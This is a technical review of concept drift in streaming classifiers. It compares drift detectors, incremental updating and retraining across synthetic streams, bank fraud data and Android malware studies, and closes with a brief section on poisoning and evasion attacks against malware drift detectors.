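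Once a detector is present, its speed has little effect on accuracy. In *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, the labels reversed every 20,000 examples, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A Hoeffding tree was 83.4% accurate with the new detectors, which raised the alarm after about 38 examples, and 82.9% accurate with Page-Hinkley, which took about 230. The wrong labels lower both scores. A model that scores 83.4% on this stream would score about 92% on clean labels, which agrees with the results of Barros and colleagues.

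### Why naive Bayes scores 58%

The score of 58% follows almost exactly from how naive Bayes counts. What follows is a calculation from the definition of the stream.

Plain counts from n old examples keep their majority until about n new ones have arrived. On MIXED, the old and new examples contradict each other completely, so the model follows whichever rule has more examples behind it. Call the original rule A and the reversed rule B, and suppose that naive Bayes is 92% accurate when it follows the right one. With 20,000 examples between reversals, the stream goes like this:

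| Examples | Current rule | Examples of A and B at the end | Rule the model follows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20,000 | A | 20,000 and 0 | A | 92% |
| 20,001–40,000 | B | 20,000 and 20,000 | A | 8% |
| 40,001–60,000 | A | 40,000 and 20,000 | A | 92% |
| 60,001–80,000 | B | 40,000 and 40,000 | A | 8% |
| 80,001–100,000 | A | 60,000 and 40,000 | A | 92% |

The average is 58.4%, close to the 58.3% that Barros and colleagues measured. So the model was right for three fifths of the stream and almost always wrong for the rest, rather than guessing throughout. A longer stream doesn't help, because the old counts grow as fast as the new ones.

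A classifier can recover from a reversal by retraining or by gradually forgetting old examples. With a fading factor of 0.99, examples of the old rule make up less than half of the total weight after 69 new examples, as calculated earlier, and each reversal causes about 58 extra errors. Four reversals in a stream of 100,000 examples would therefore lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and noisier estimates would lower it slightly more.

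The same method gives a rough estimate for pure alarm-triggered retraining. If the alarm comes after 100 examples and the program then collects 500 more, the old model makes about 500 extra errors per reversal, or two percentage points over the stream. A frozen naive Bayes model would then be about 90% accurate, if 500 examples are enough to learn the rule. That is far more accurate than plain counts and slightly less accurate than fading counts.

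The nearest-neighbour results support this explanation, since that method keeps only recent examples. Without a detector, it made about 440 more errors per reversal on the shortest streams and 430 more on the streams of 100,000. A memory of the latest 1,000 examples would cause roughly that many extra errors, because about 500 examples with the new labels must arrive before they outnumber the old ones.

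### Why the Hoeffding tree starts slowly

A Hoeffding tree normally splits a leaf only when one attribute is clearly more informative than the rest, but on MIXED v and w are equally informative. Each has a calculated information gain of about 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for the best split on y. Any observed difference between the gains of v and w is due to chance, so the first split normally doesn't happen until the tie threshold allows it. With the default settings given earlier, that takes 3,224 examples, or 3,400 if the program checks every 200.

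On the shortest streams in the first table, the labels had already reversed by then. Up to that point the tree was a single leaf, and if its leaves use naive Bayes, as is common, it was a naive Bayes model. This probably explains why the two methods scored almost the same on those streams.

The reversal also weakens the evidence for a good split. After 2,000 examples of one rule and 1,400 of the other, the opposite relations between v and the label mostly cancel out in the leaf's counts, and the gain of v drops from 0.19 to less than 0.01.

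With more time between reversals, the tree can recover without a detector. The tests on v, w and y that work for one rule also work for its opposite, so the old splits remain useful and only the labels at the leaves are wrong. Each new split creates leaves whose feature counts come only from later examples. This fits the rise in accuracy from 59.3% to 85.8% as the reversals moved further apart, but even with 400,000 examples per concept, the tree was almost nine points less accurate than the version with a detector.

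### A linear model can keep up

If mixed features were the main problem, a linear model should do badly on MIXED too. It can in fact reach about 91%.

In half of the examples, v and w are both true or both false, which settles the label. A linear model gets all of these right if it gives v and w large enough weights. In the other half, the label depends on the wavy curve, which a linear model can only approximate with a straight line. The best line is horizontal, at y = 0.615, and misclassifies 17.2% of these examples. That is 8.6% of all examples, so a linear model can reach at most 91.4% accuracy. Naive Bayes can do slightly better because its boundary can curve when x is more spread out in one class than in the other.

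A linear model can also switch from one rule to its opposite without new structure, by changing the signs of its weights. In the original experiment, the perceptron had a final error of 10.0% on MIXED without a detector and 11.1% with one. Both are close to the limit of 8.6%, so updating alone was enough.

The other two learners in that experiment did much worse without a detector. DDM cut a neural network's error from 24.0% to 6.5%, but a decision tree's only from 49.1% to 46.5%. The tree's result is hard to explain, because on SINE2, which uses the same curve without the booleans, DDM cut the tree's error from 47.7% to 10.0%. The reason is unlikely to be that trees handle mixed data badly in general, since the Hoeffding tree with RDDM was over 90% accurate on MIXED.

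Booleans can even make a rule easier for a linear model. Suppose the third condition were simply y < 0.5. A linear model could then be right every time. But if v and w were numbers between 0 and 1 that counted as true above 0.5, a linear rule that weighted the three conditions equally would be right only 87.5% of the time, because one extreme value could outweigh two mild ones.

### The same collapse without mixed features

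Barros and colleagues ran the same test on streams with other kinds of features. These are the accuracies without and with RDDM, for streams of 100,000 examples with abrupt drift:

| Stream | Features | What drifts | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIXED | 2 boolean, 2 numeric | Labels reverse | 58.3% → 91.8% | 69.8% → 92.5% | 95.5% → 97.3% |
| SINE | 2 numeric | Labels reverse | 56.7% → 87.3% | 66.0% → 92.4% | 91.2% → 92.5% |
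| LED | 24 boolean | Features swap roles | 57.9% → 73.4% | 65.0% → 73.4% | 59.7% → 59.7% |
| Agrawal, rules 1–5 | 9 of several kinds | The rule changes | 57.6% → 66.1% | 58.6% → 74.9% | 65.2% → 65.2% |
| Waveform | 40 numeric | Features swap roles | 76.9% → 80.2% | 79.6% → 80.0% | 81.0% → 81.0% |

The detector raised the accuracy of naive Bayes by 33 points on MIXED. On streams with only numeric features, it raised accuracy by 31 points on SINE but only 3 on Waveform. The gain follows the severity of the drift more closely than the type of feature. Nearest neighbours gained little or nothing on any of these streams, because the method already discards old examples.

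Complete reversals are also common in tests built from real data. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017), for example, describes a stream made from census records with six numeric and eight categorical features. Its designers created the drift by switching the labels at fixed points. Such a reversal is the worst case for a model that never forgets, but real concepts rarely turn into their exact opposites.

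### Practical problems with mixed features

Mixed features cause some difficulties of their own. *Extension OL-MDISF*, a 2025 paper on online learning, treats mixed types, drift and missing values as a single problem.

The most basic difficulty is that numeric values can be much larger than booleans. In gradient descent, the change to each weight is proportional to the value of its feature. Suppose a lender's model starts with all weights at 0 and a step size of 0.1, and the first applicant earns €50,000 and defaults. The weight of a boolean that is true for this applicant rises by 0.05, while the weight of the salary rises by 2,500. The model will then predict with near certainty that any applicant with a normal salary will default. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a similar problem, because a €1,000 difference in salary adds a million to the squared distance between two applicants, while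 a difference in a boolean adds 1. Decision trees avoid this problem because they only test whether a number exceeds a threshold.

The usual solution is to rescale each numeric feature by its average and spread. With a stored dataset, an engineer can calculate both before training. On a stream, the program has to estimate them from the examples so far, and they may drift. If the program keeps the old scale, the rescaled inputs grow or shrink as salaries change, but if it updates the scale, it applies existing weights to inputs on a different scale from the one they were learned on.

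Every feature in MIXED lies between 0 and 1, so scale is not a problem and even favours nearest neighbours. Two examples with different booleans are at least 1 apart, while in a memory of 1,000 examples, the five nearest with the same booleans as the example being classified usually lie within about 0.08 of it. The method therefore usually compares examples that have the same booleans, which helps to explain its high accuracy.

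Rare booleans are a second difficulty, because gradient descent changes a boolean's weight only when the feature is true. Suppose that one app in 1,000 requests a certain permission, and that after drift the permission's weight should fall from 2 to −2. With a step size of 0.1, each appearance changes the weight by less than 0.1, so the full change takes more than 40 appearances, or about 40,000 apps. Retraining can use the same few appearances many times, although it may then overfit to them. Some versions of gradient descent give rare features larger steps.

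Naive Bayes has a different problem with numeric features. It can count boolean values, but it often assumes that the numeric values in each class follow a normal curve. Suppose that fraudulent payments used to be around €100 and are now around €300. Once the model has seen equally many of both, its curve for fraud peaks at the average, €200, even though fraudsters never used that amount.

The reverse mistake, treating a boolean as a number, can be much worse. The generator in scikit-multiflow returns v and w as 0.0 and 1.0 in the same array as x and y, so a learner can't distinguish them unless someone specifies which columns are boolean. This does little harm on MIXED, because v and w are true half the time. But if a feature is true for 1% of fraudulent payments and 0.1% of genuine ones, a true value multiplies the odds of fraud by ten. A learner that modeled the feature with normal curves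 of the same means and standard deviations would multiply the odds by more than 10¹⁹⁰, overriding all the other features.

### Agrawal and SEA streams

The best evidence on stronger learners comes from Amekoe and colleagues. Two of their five artificial streams come from the Agrawal generator, which creates loan applicants and sorts them into two groups by one of ten rules. Each applicant has six discrete and three continuous features, including salary, age, education level, make of car and loan size. These streams mix data types, but they test categorical and numeric features more than boolean ones.

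In the SEA streams, all three features are numeric. An example belongs to class 1 if the first two add up to no more than a threshold; the third is irrelevant. The threshold moves from 8 to 9, then 7, then 9.5. If the features are spread evenly from 0 to 10, as is usual, these changes reverse only 8.5%, 16% and 21% of the labels. The Hyperplane stream is also all numeric, and the flat boundary between its classes moves continuously.

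Each stream had a million examples. The first 100,000 were used both for the tuning and to train each model's first version. Tuning was limited to 30 trials and six hours per model. The remaining 900,000 examples came in 90 batches of about 10,000. Some learners updated after every example. Others waited for a full batch, then retrained from scratch on 70% of it, holding back the rest for checks, as engineers often do.

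The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of class 1 above a random member of the other class. A perfect model scores 100 and guessing scores 50. These are the averages without label delay:

| Model | How it changed | Agrawal, abrupt | Agrawal, gradual | Hyperplane | SEA, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Retrained per batch | 97.4 | 96.3 | 92.9 | 88.8 |
| TabSRA (neural network) | Retrained per batch | 97.1 | 95.7 | 93.1 | 88.9 |
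| TabSRA (neural network) | Updated per batch | 97.2 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| Decision tree | Retrained per batch | 96.1 | 95.1 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Adaptive random forest | Updated per example | 94.8 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | Updated per example | 93.9 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Hoeffding tree | Updated per example | 86.5 | 79.8 | 65.8 | 88.3 |
| Logistic regression | Updated per example | 58.3 | 58.1 | 94.9 | 88.9 |

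Retrained XGBoost led on both mixed-data Agrawal streams, where updated logistic regression was barely better than guessing. On all-numeric SEA, every model scored about the same. Feature types may not explain this difference, because the streams also differ in other ways.

Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, which can't express several of the Agrawal rules because they work like a decision tree, with different conditions for different groups of applicants. On Hyperplane, where the true boundary is flat, the updated logistic regression had the highest score of all. It could also express the SEA rule exactly, so its score of only 89 there probably reflects wrong labels in the data, which would limit every other model as well.

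TabSRA gives the fairest comparison of updating with retraining, because its two versions differ only in how the model changes. On the Agrawal streams, they scored within 0.1 points of each other. Mixed features therefore did not put updating at a disadvantage when the learner could represent the classification rules, at least with batches of 10,000.

The comparison between single trees is less exact. On the mixed Agrawal data, a retrained decision tree beat the Hoeffding adaptive tree by 2.3 points under abrupt drift and by 5.4 under gradual drift. On the numeric Hyperplane data, the adaptive tree was 3.5 points better. The plain Hoeffding tree, which can't drop old splits, did worse on Hyperplane than on Agrawal.

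Tuning accounts for some of the adaptive random forest's deficit. Amekoe and colleagues tuned its settings on the first Agrawal rule, and the forest matched the retrained models while that rule held. It did poorly when the data drifted to the next rule, but its score was nearly perfect again when the first rule returned. The features were of the same kinds throughout, so the mix of types alone doesn't explain the drop. The settings also limited the trees to six levels, which may have been too few for some of the later rules.

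### How late labels affect the comparison

Amekoe and colleagues then repeated the tests with label delays that averaged up to 70,000 examples. The Agrawal and SEA rules changed every 250,000 examples, so with the longest delay a model could see more than a quarter of a concept's examples before receiving any of their labels. All the learners recovered more slowly. They lost a lot of accuracy on Agrawal and Hyperplane but very little on SEA, where an outdated model is still mostly right. The best retrained model usually matched or beat the best per-example learner, however long the delay.

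The delay adds the same number of examples to both waits, as in the earlier calculation. With the longest delay, a per-example learner waits about 70,000 examples before it can start learning a new rule, and a batch learner waits up to 80,000.

Nearly all labels in this test arrived after almost the same delay. The researchers drew each delay from a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of only about 265 when the mean is 70,000. In fraud detection, by contrast, the delay depends heavily on the class.

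Averaged over the different delays, retraining XGBoost was also faster than updating the adaptive random forest, at 1,689 seconds per stream compared with 3,702. Logistic regression took only 84 seconds. TabSRA took 2,117 seconds to retrain and 2,686 to update. These times depend partly on the software, since the per-example learners all came from one Python library.

### Bank fraud

The bank data came from a French banking group and covered September 2021 to August 2022. Each example was a newly added account number, and the task was to predict whether someone would use it for fraudulent transfers within 30 days. The bank identified most frauds within a few days, but it labelled an account genuine only after the full 30 days. So a per-example learner could use September's frauds in September, while a model retrained monthly had to wait until early November.

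Early labels can also bias the classifier. On any given day, the new fraud labels belong to accounts from the past few days, while the new genuine labels belong to accounts from a month ago. If the typical transfer has grown in the meantime, the classifier will learn to treat large amounts as a sign of fraud.

The models learned from the first three months, and the test ran from January to August. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many frauds a model finds and how many of its warnings are right. Guessing would score about 0.1 out of 100, because only about one account in 1,000 was fraudulent. These were the average scores for three kinds of learner:

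| Learner | Never changed | Updated | Retrained on 1 month | Retrained on 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 19.9 | not tested | 19.2 | 23.4 |
| TabSRA | 14.8 | 18.3 | 15.7 | 18.9 |
| Single tree | 6.8 | 8.8 (Hoeffding tree) | 8.0 | 11.9 |

With TabSRA and the single trees, updating beat retraining on one month of data but lost to retraining on three. A month contains only about 540 frauds, so a model trained on one month has few to learn from, while an updated model keeps some of what it learned from earlier frauds. The same effect appears with XGBoost, whose original model, trained on three months, did slightly better on average than one retrained each month on a single month of data.

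The adaptive random forest averaged 14.2, well below XGBoost. Even the XGBoost model that was never updated beat the forest in all eight months. Retraining can't explain that model's lead, so most of the forest's deficit must come from the learner and its handling of rare frauds. Unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Amekoe and colleagues tried 15 settings for the per-example learners and only ten for the others. The 15 included ways to compensate for the rarity of fraud, and the per-example learners did particularly badly without them.

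Adding drift detection to the Hoeffding tree made it perform worse on the fraud data. The Hoeffding adaptive tree, which has drift detectors, averaged 2.0 against the plain tree's 8.8, although it had clearly beaten the plain tree on the Agrawal streams. Amekoe and colleagues suspect that the detectors responded mainly to errors on genuine accounts, which vastly outnumber the fraudulent ones. The tree may then have discarded branches that recognised particular kinds of fraud, some of which came back later.

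## What malware detection shows about the choice

Malware is a hard test for any method of keeping a classifier up to date, because attackers cause much of the drift on purpose. When a detector starts to catch a malicious program, the program's makers have a reason to change it.

Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022), in *Fast & Furious*, measured the effect of drift on two collections of Android apps. DREBIN has 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones. Their sample from AndroZoo, a larger archive, has 213,928 benign apps and 70,340 malicious ones. In cross-validation that mixed all periods of the AndroZoo sample, a random forest caught 70.3% of the malware. It caught only 41.7% when they trained it on the older half and tested it on the newer half. In both tests, about 91% of the apps it flagged were malicious. The malware had changed much more than the benign apps.

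Attackers also return to old methods. In the AndroZoo dataset, a feature linked to receiving text messages repeatedly dropped out of use and came back, as Google restricted apps' access to text messages and attackers found ways around the restrictions. A model that forgets quickly has to learn these patterns again.

Labels are another problem. Most of these studies rely on VirusTotal and count an app as malware if at least four, seven or ten antivirus engines flag it, depending on the study. A new malicious app that no engine recognises yet would be labelled benign. Several of the studies also discard apps with only a few detections, which an operator can't do. Hussain and Muzaffar's *Online Learning-Based Android Malware Detection Using API Call Graphs and Drift Detection* (2025) assumes that malware circulates for about 40 days before anyone submits it to VirusTotal. Yet in their experiment,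 as in most of the others, the model gets the correct label immediately.

Finally, new software brings new features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, counted about 100,000 different features, such as permissions and web addresses, in Android apps from the first three months of 2015. By the end of 2021, the total had reached 3.6 million.

### Updating the classifier or also rebuilding its features

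A feature extractor turns each app into numbers for the classifier. In *Fast & Furious*, the extractor kept the 100 most frequent words from each of several text fields, such as the list of permissions. The classifier therefore received no information about new words in later apps.

Ceschin and colleagues therefore compared two responses to a drift alarm. "Update" adapts the classifier to recent apps but keeps the old vocabulary. "Retrain" discards the old classifier and vocabulary, chooses a new vocabulary from the recent apps and trains a new classifier on them. The recent apps are those that arrived since DDM's warning or those still in ADWIN's window. The classifier also learned from every app between alarms, so both versions combine continuous updating with a response to alarms.

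They tested a linear classifier trained by gradient descent and an adaptive random forest with its internal detectors switched off. For comparison, they also retrained each learner every month on all earlier apps, with a new vocabulary each time. They call this an "incremental windowed classifier", but it is a form of scheduled retraining. These are the F1 scores, including some with KSWIN, a detector that compares the latest results in a window with older ones:

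| Learner and trigger | DREBIN, update | DREBIN, retrain | AndroZoo, update | AndroZoo, retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, DDM | 79.2 | 80.5 | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| Forest, EDDM | 82.3 | 82.9 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
| Forest, ADWIN | 82.7 | 84.4 | 65.9 | 75.1 |
| Linear, DDM | 87.6 | 87.7 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| Linear, ADWIN | 88.7 | 89.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Linear, KSWIN | 88.5 | 87.7 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Forest, every month | – | 80.0 | – | 11.4 |
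| Linear, every month | – | 73.4 | – | 9.2 |

Rebuilding the extractor gave a higher score in 10 of the study's 16 comparisons, including all four with ADWIN. The gain was large only for the forest with ADWIN on AndroZoo. The choice of detector often mattered more. On AndroZoo, both learners scored around 40 with EDDM, whichever response followed its alarms.

The monthly models did very badly on AndroZoo. The forest caught almost 70% of the malware in January 2017 but less than 5% in March 2019. Ceschin and colleagues blame the complexity of the data, which contain 1,166 malware families compared with 178 in DREBIN. The growing training set probably made detection worse, because new malware was a small part of it and a vocabulary of the most frequent words in the whole history leaves little room for new words.

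But this can't be the full explanation. The forest trained once on the older half of AndroZoo had an F1 score of 57.1 on the newer half, and it's hard to see why monthly retraining on even more data would cut that to 11.4. Much of the difference may come from the scoring. The monthly models' scores appear to be averages over months, which would give a quiet month late in the stream as much weight as a busy one, while the other scores seem to be calculated over all apps together.

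Ceschin and colleagues repeated the test from ten starting points. The monthly models were again far behind on AndroZoo, but the monthly forest did well on DREBIN. They conclude that resetting a classifier after alarms is better than resetting it on a schedule. Their evidence applies only to schedules that keep all old data, because they didn't test monthly retraining on recent apps alone.

### Whether the features have to change

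The "retrain" option in *Fast & Furious* changes the vocabulary and the classifier together, so its gains may not come from the vocabulary. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues collected about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and retrained two versions of a neural network every month on the latest three months of data. One version chose a new set of 20,000 features each time, while the other kept the 20,000 chosen in early 2015.

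The versions with fixed and reselected features had almost the same F1 scores for the whole seven years, and the fixed features were slightly better towards the end. Chen and colleagues suspect that frequent reselection picks up features that are useful only briefly. The result was similar with 10,000 or 50,000 features, with less training data, with two linear classifiers, and on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. The data did drift, since a network that they never retrained got steadily worse, but retraining on the old features was enough to deal with it.

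By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 Android features still appeared in any recent app. That is more than twice the vocabulary in *Fast & Furious*, which had 1,000 features for DREBIN and 800 for AndroZoo. A small vocabulary may go out of date sooner, which could help explain why the two studies differ.

An engineer can keep updating the same neural network while the features stay fixed, but usually has to retrain it from scratch if the features must change.

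Chen and colleagues found an exception when the labels were unreliable. They tested DroidEvolver, a group of five linear models that can update with each new app and add new features as they appear. It normally trains on the group's own predictions instead of true labels. With true labels, its F1 score was above 0.8, and adding new features made almost no difference. With its own predictions, the score fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and adding new features helped. The drop began in the first month of testing, as the models trained on their own wrong predictions. This test covered only 2015 and 2016, with 1,000 apps a month.

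The abstract of *Fast & Furious* reports gains over DroidEvolver of 22.05 points on DREBIN and 8.77 on AndroZoo. Ceschin and colleagues couldn't get the original code to work, so they compared their method with their own approximation of DroidEvolver. Their method also used true labels, which gave it a large advantage.

### How many retrainings alarms can save

Alarms can greatly reduce the number of retrainings. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) added retraining to three existing malware detectors, Drebin, DroidDet and MaMaDroid, without changing their design. They trained each detector on apps from 2012 and tested it on apps from the 28 quarters from 2013 to 2019. The score was the average of the share of malware caught and the share of benign apps let through, so guessing would score 0.5.

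One version of each malware detector was retrained every quarter, 28 times in all. The other was checked every quarter with a Page-Hinkley test on its score and retrained only after an alarm. With alarms, Drebin and MaMaDroid each needed seven retrainings and DroidDet needed eight. On average, retraining only after an alarm reduced performance by 2.3% compared with quarterly retraining. Both versions did much better than detectors that were never retrained.

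However, the timing of the alarms may have contributed little. Each quarter had only 30 malicious apps, so the score had a typical random error of about four percentage points. The test fired when the accumulated shortfall exceeded two points. Chance alone would be expected to set it off about once a year, roughly as often as it did fire. A yearly schedule might have done just as well, but the study didn't include one.

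The alarms also saved less labelling than Molina-Coronado and colleagues imply when they argue that fewer retrainings mean fewer apps to label. Their test monitors the share of malware caught and the share of benign apps let through, so it requires true labels every quarter even if no retraining follows.

They had more success in reducing the labelling itself. Their program groups apps with similar code, asks experts to label one representative of each of the most unusual groups, and gives the other apps in the group the same label. These are the average scores of the three detectors with different training data:

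| Training data | Retrained every quarter | Retrained after alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All apps so far | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Latest 1,000 apps | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Latest 100 apps | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Apps from selected groups, 70% labelled | 0.82 | 0.81 |

With quarterly retraining, labelling 45% of the apps was enough to match the score for all data, and labelling 15% gave 0.78.

Retraining on the latest 100 apps after an alarm scored low mainly because of MaMaDroid, which scored 0.52 and had only one alarm in seven years. If a new model is poor from the start, its score can't fall far below its own average, so the Page-Hinkley test may never raise another alarm.

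### Tests on malware families

Two studies from San José State University tested detectors that use only the inputs. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, sorted the apps of five Android malware families by date and split them into batches of 50. A program clustered the apps in each pair of neighbouring batches and raised an alarm if the clusters suddenly became more or less distinct. Mishra and Stamp then tested four kinds of classifier on distinguishing each family from another one.

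Retraining at every batch required 423 models. Retraining only after drift alarms required 256 and lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The reduction in the number of models ranged from 31% for the Malap family to 49% for Boxer.

In August 2026, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, extended the test to all 20 ordered pairs of the five families. Combined with four learners and five strategies, this made 400 experiments. Their new detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch and raises an alarm when the share of later apps outside it changes. They compared it with the clustering method and with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test for differences between two sets of inputs. These are the results for a neural network,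 with a typical setting for each detector:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | all |
| Retrained at every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Alarms, one-class support vector machine | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Alarms, clustering | 94.8% | about 58% |
| Alarms, maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | about 69% |

The new detector lost 1.8 percentage points compared with constant retraining and was also the fastest of the three to run.

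But the experiment differs greatly from malware detection in practice. The classifiers only had to distinguish one malware family from another, such as adware from a program that sends expensive text messages, and were never trained or tested on benign apps. Each model learned from 60 apps, 30 per family. When the program retrained at every batch, it used the first 30 apps of the batch and tested the model on the last 20, so it never had to wait for labels.

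The researchers also tuned each model on its test data, because the batches were too small to set aside other data. This favoured frequent retraining, although the researchers argue that it affected every strategy similarly. A program that retrained at every batch could tune a model to each batch it was scored on, whereas the static model was tuned only to the first batch. The researchers also chose the detectors' settings with knowledge of the results, which makes the alarms look better than an operator could expect them to be.

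Neither study tried a schedule that retrained the classifier as few times as the alarms did. Retraining at every third batch would have saved about as much work as the new detector did, but nobody knows how accurate the classifier would have been.

### Classifiers that learn from every app

Hussain and Muzaffar tested the opposite approach, with learners that update after each app. They used 16,208 Android apps from 2019 to 2021, half of them malicious, and described each by the order in which its code calls system functions. These were the average accuracies without a drift detector:

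| Learner | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, gradient descent | 95.4% |
| Passive-aggressive classifier | 94.0% |
| Hoeffding tree | 87.1% |
| Adaptive random forest | 76.8% |

The passive-aggressive classifier is also linear, but it changes only when it gets an example wrong or nearly wrong.

Hussain and Muzaffar then added five detectors, each of which reset the model after an alarm. The two linear classifiers did best when no reset happened, while the Hoeffding tree improved to between 88% and 89%. This fits the earlier pattern that retraining helps learners that cannot forget old data, and it agrees with Dasari's results for logistic regression, including those on network attacks.

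The linear classifiers also caused few alarms. DDM raised five alarms for the tree and none for either linear classifier. The results therefore give little evidence on whether the detectors could help the linear classifiers after a large drift.

The high accuracies are hard to compare with those in other studies, because malware made up half of this stream but only 4% of DREBIN. Hussain and Muzaffar also didn't test a model that stays frozen until an alarm. Ceschin and colleagues didn't either, since their classifiers kept learning between alarms. Molina-Coronado and colleagues left out incremental updating. The studies suggest that both approaches can work on malware, but none compares the two with the same learner and data.

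In *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics*, Diamantopoulos, Natsos and Symeonidis (2026) compared an ordinary random forest with an adaptive one that learned from each example in turn. Which did better depended on whether they split the data randomly or by date. They used 28,213 snapshots of computers' processor, memory, disk and network use, about 45% of them from infected machines. On a random split, the ordinary forest did better. When they trained both on malware from the first year and tested them on the following years, the adaptive forest did better on every measure, with an accuracy of about 78%.

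The ordinary forest never changed after the first year, so the comparison shows that adapting helps, but not that incremental updates work better than retraining. The snapshots also came from only 104 malware variants, recorded every ten seconds. If neighbouring snapshots stayed together in the stream, the adaptive forest could learn from one and then classify another that was almost identical.

The researchers also withheld some of the malware labels from the adaptive forest. Its accuracy was about 75% with 90% of the labels and about 65% with half. It beat the static forest even with less than a quarter of them. But the researchers seem to have withheld labels at random from single snapshots, so the forest would still have learned about nearly every variant. In practice, analysts may miss a new variant completely.

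### Malware that a model used to catch

An updated model can catch more malware overall and still miss some that the old version caught. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues call this security regression in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 malicious apps. After an update, it catches five of the ten it had missed but misses three it used to catch. Its total rises to 92, so average scores don't show that three apps can now get through again.

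Ghiani and colleagues updated a neural network every three months on two sets of Android apps, ELSA and TESSERACT. One version continued training on the new data only, and another on the new data together with all the old data. They also tried a remedy that penalises the network for changing its outputs, especially on examples the old version got right. After each update, they tested the network on apps from all the periods so far:

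| Training | ELSA, newly missed | ELSA, caught | TESSERACT, newly missed | TESSERACT, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| New data, with the penalty | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| New and all old data | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

"Newly missed" malware is malware that a classifier caught before an update but missed afterwards. Its share reached 6.4% with a linear classifier and 7.1% with a larger network that reads an app's instructions.

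The penalty makes it harder for a network to adapt. When Ghiani and colleagues tested the TESSERACT network on current and future apps, the penalty cut the share of malware caught from 70.8% to 61.9%. Training on all the old data avoids this problem but takes more and more computation as samples accumulate, and the paper cites an estimate of 450,000 new malware samples a day.

Updating on every batch creates more opportunities for security regression than retraining a few times a year, because a model's verdicts don't change between updates. But one retraining could cause more regression than one small update, especially if the retraining leaves out old data. Ghiani and colleagues didn't test this, because even when they used all the data, they continued training the existing network instead of building a new one.

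Retraining makes regression easier to catch. Staff can test the new model on malware that the old one detected and reject the new model if it misses too much. An operator who updates once a day could automate the same check, but running it after every app would be impractical.

### Attacks on the training data and the drift detector

Attackers can also interfere with adaptation by adding misleading files to a model's training data or trying to keep their malware from triggering a drift detector.

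Yang, Lie and Papernot, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested both kinds of attack on a classifier paired with a drift detector. Their detectors select individual files that look unlike the training data and send them to analysts. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file benign and the analysts don't inspect it.

Attacks that worked well against the classifier alone did not always work against the classifier and drift detector together. Stronger attacks sometimes failed more often because they made the files look more unusual to the detector. The result depended on the detector's design, so operators can't assume that a drift detector will add protection, although it can.

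Planted training files can mislead a classifier under either approach. A model that updates on every batch learns from them immediately, perhaps before anyone has checked them, but their influence fades if the model gives older examples less weight. With a step size of 0.01, five planted examples in a row have a combined influence of about 5%, which halves after 69 more examples. Retraining leaves more time for checks, but a few planted files can be a large share of a small training set. If five of the 26 examples in the earlier DDM buffer were planted, they would make up 19% of the new model's training data, and their effect would last until the next retraining.

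Attackers can exploit the drift detector when a classifier retrains only after an alarm. If they change their malware slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold, the outdated model stays in use. They may also trigger retraining on data they helped supply if they cause a burst of errors. Incremental updating and scheduled retraining avoid this particular weakness because they don't depend on a detector.

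These last points are reasoning rather than experimental results. Yang and colleagues didn't attack detectors that monitor the error rate, such as DDM, or compare updating on every batch with retraining after an alarm. Their experiments can't show which approach is easier for an attacker to corrupt.
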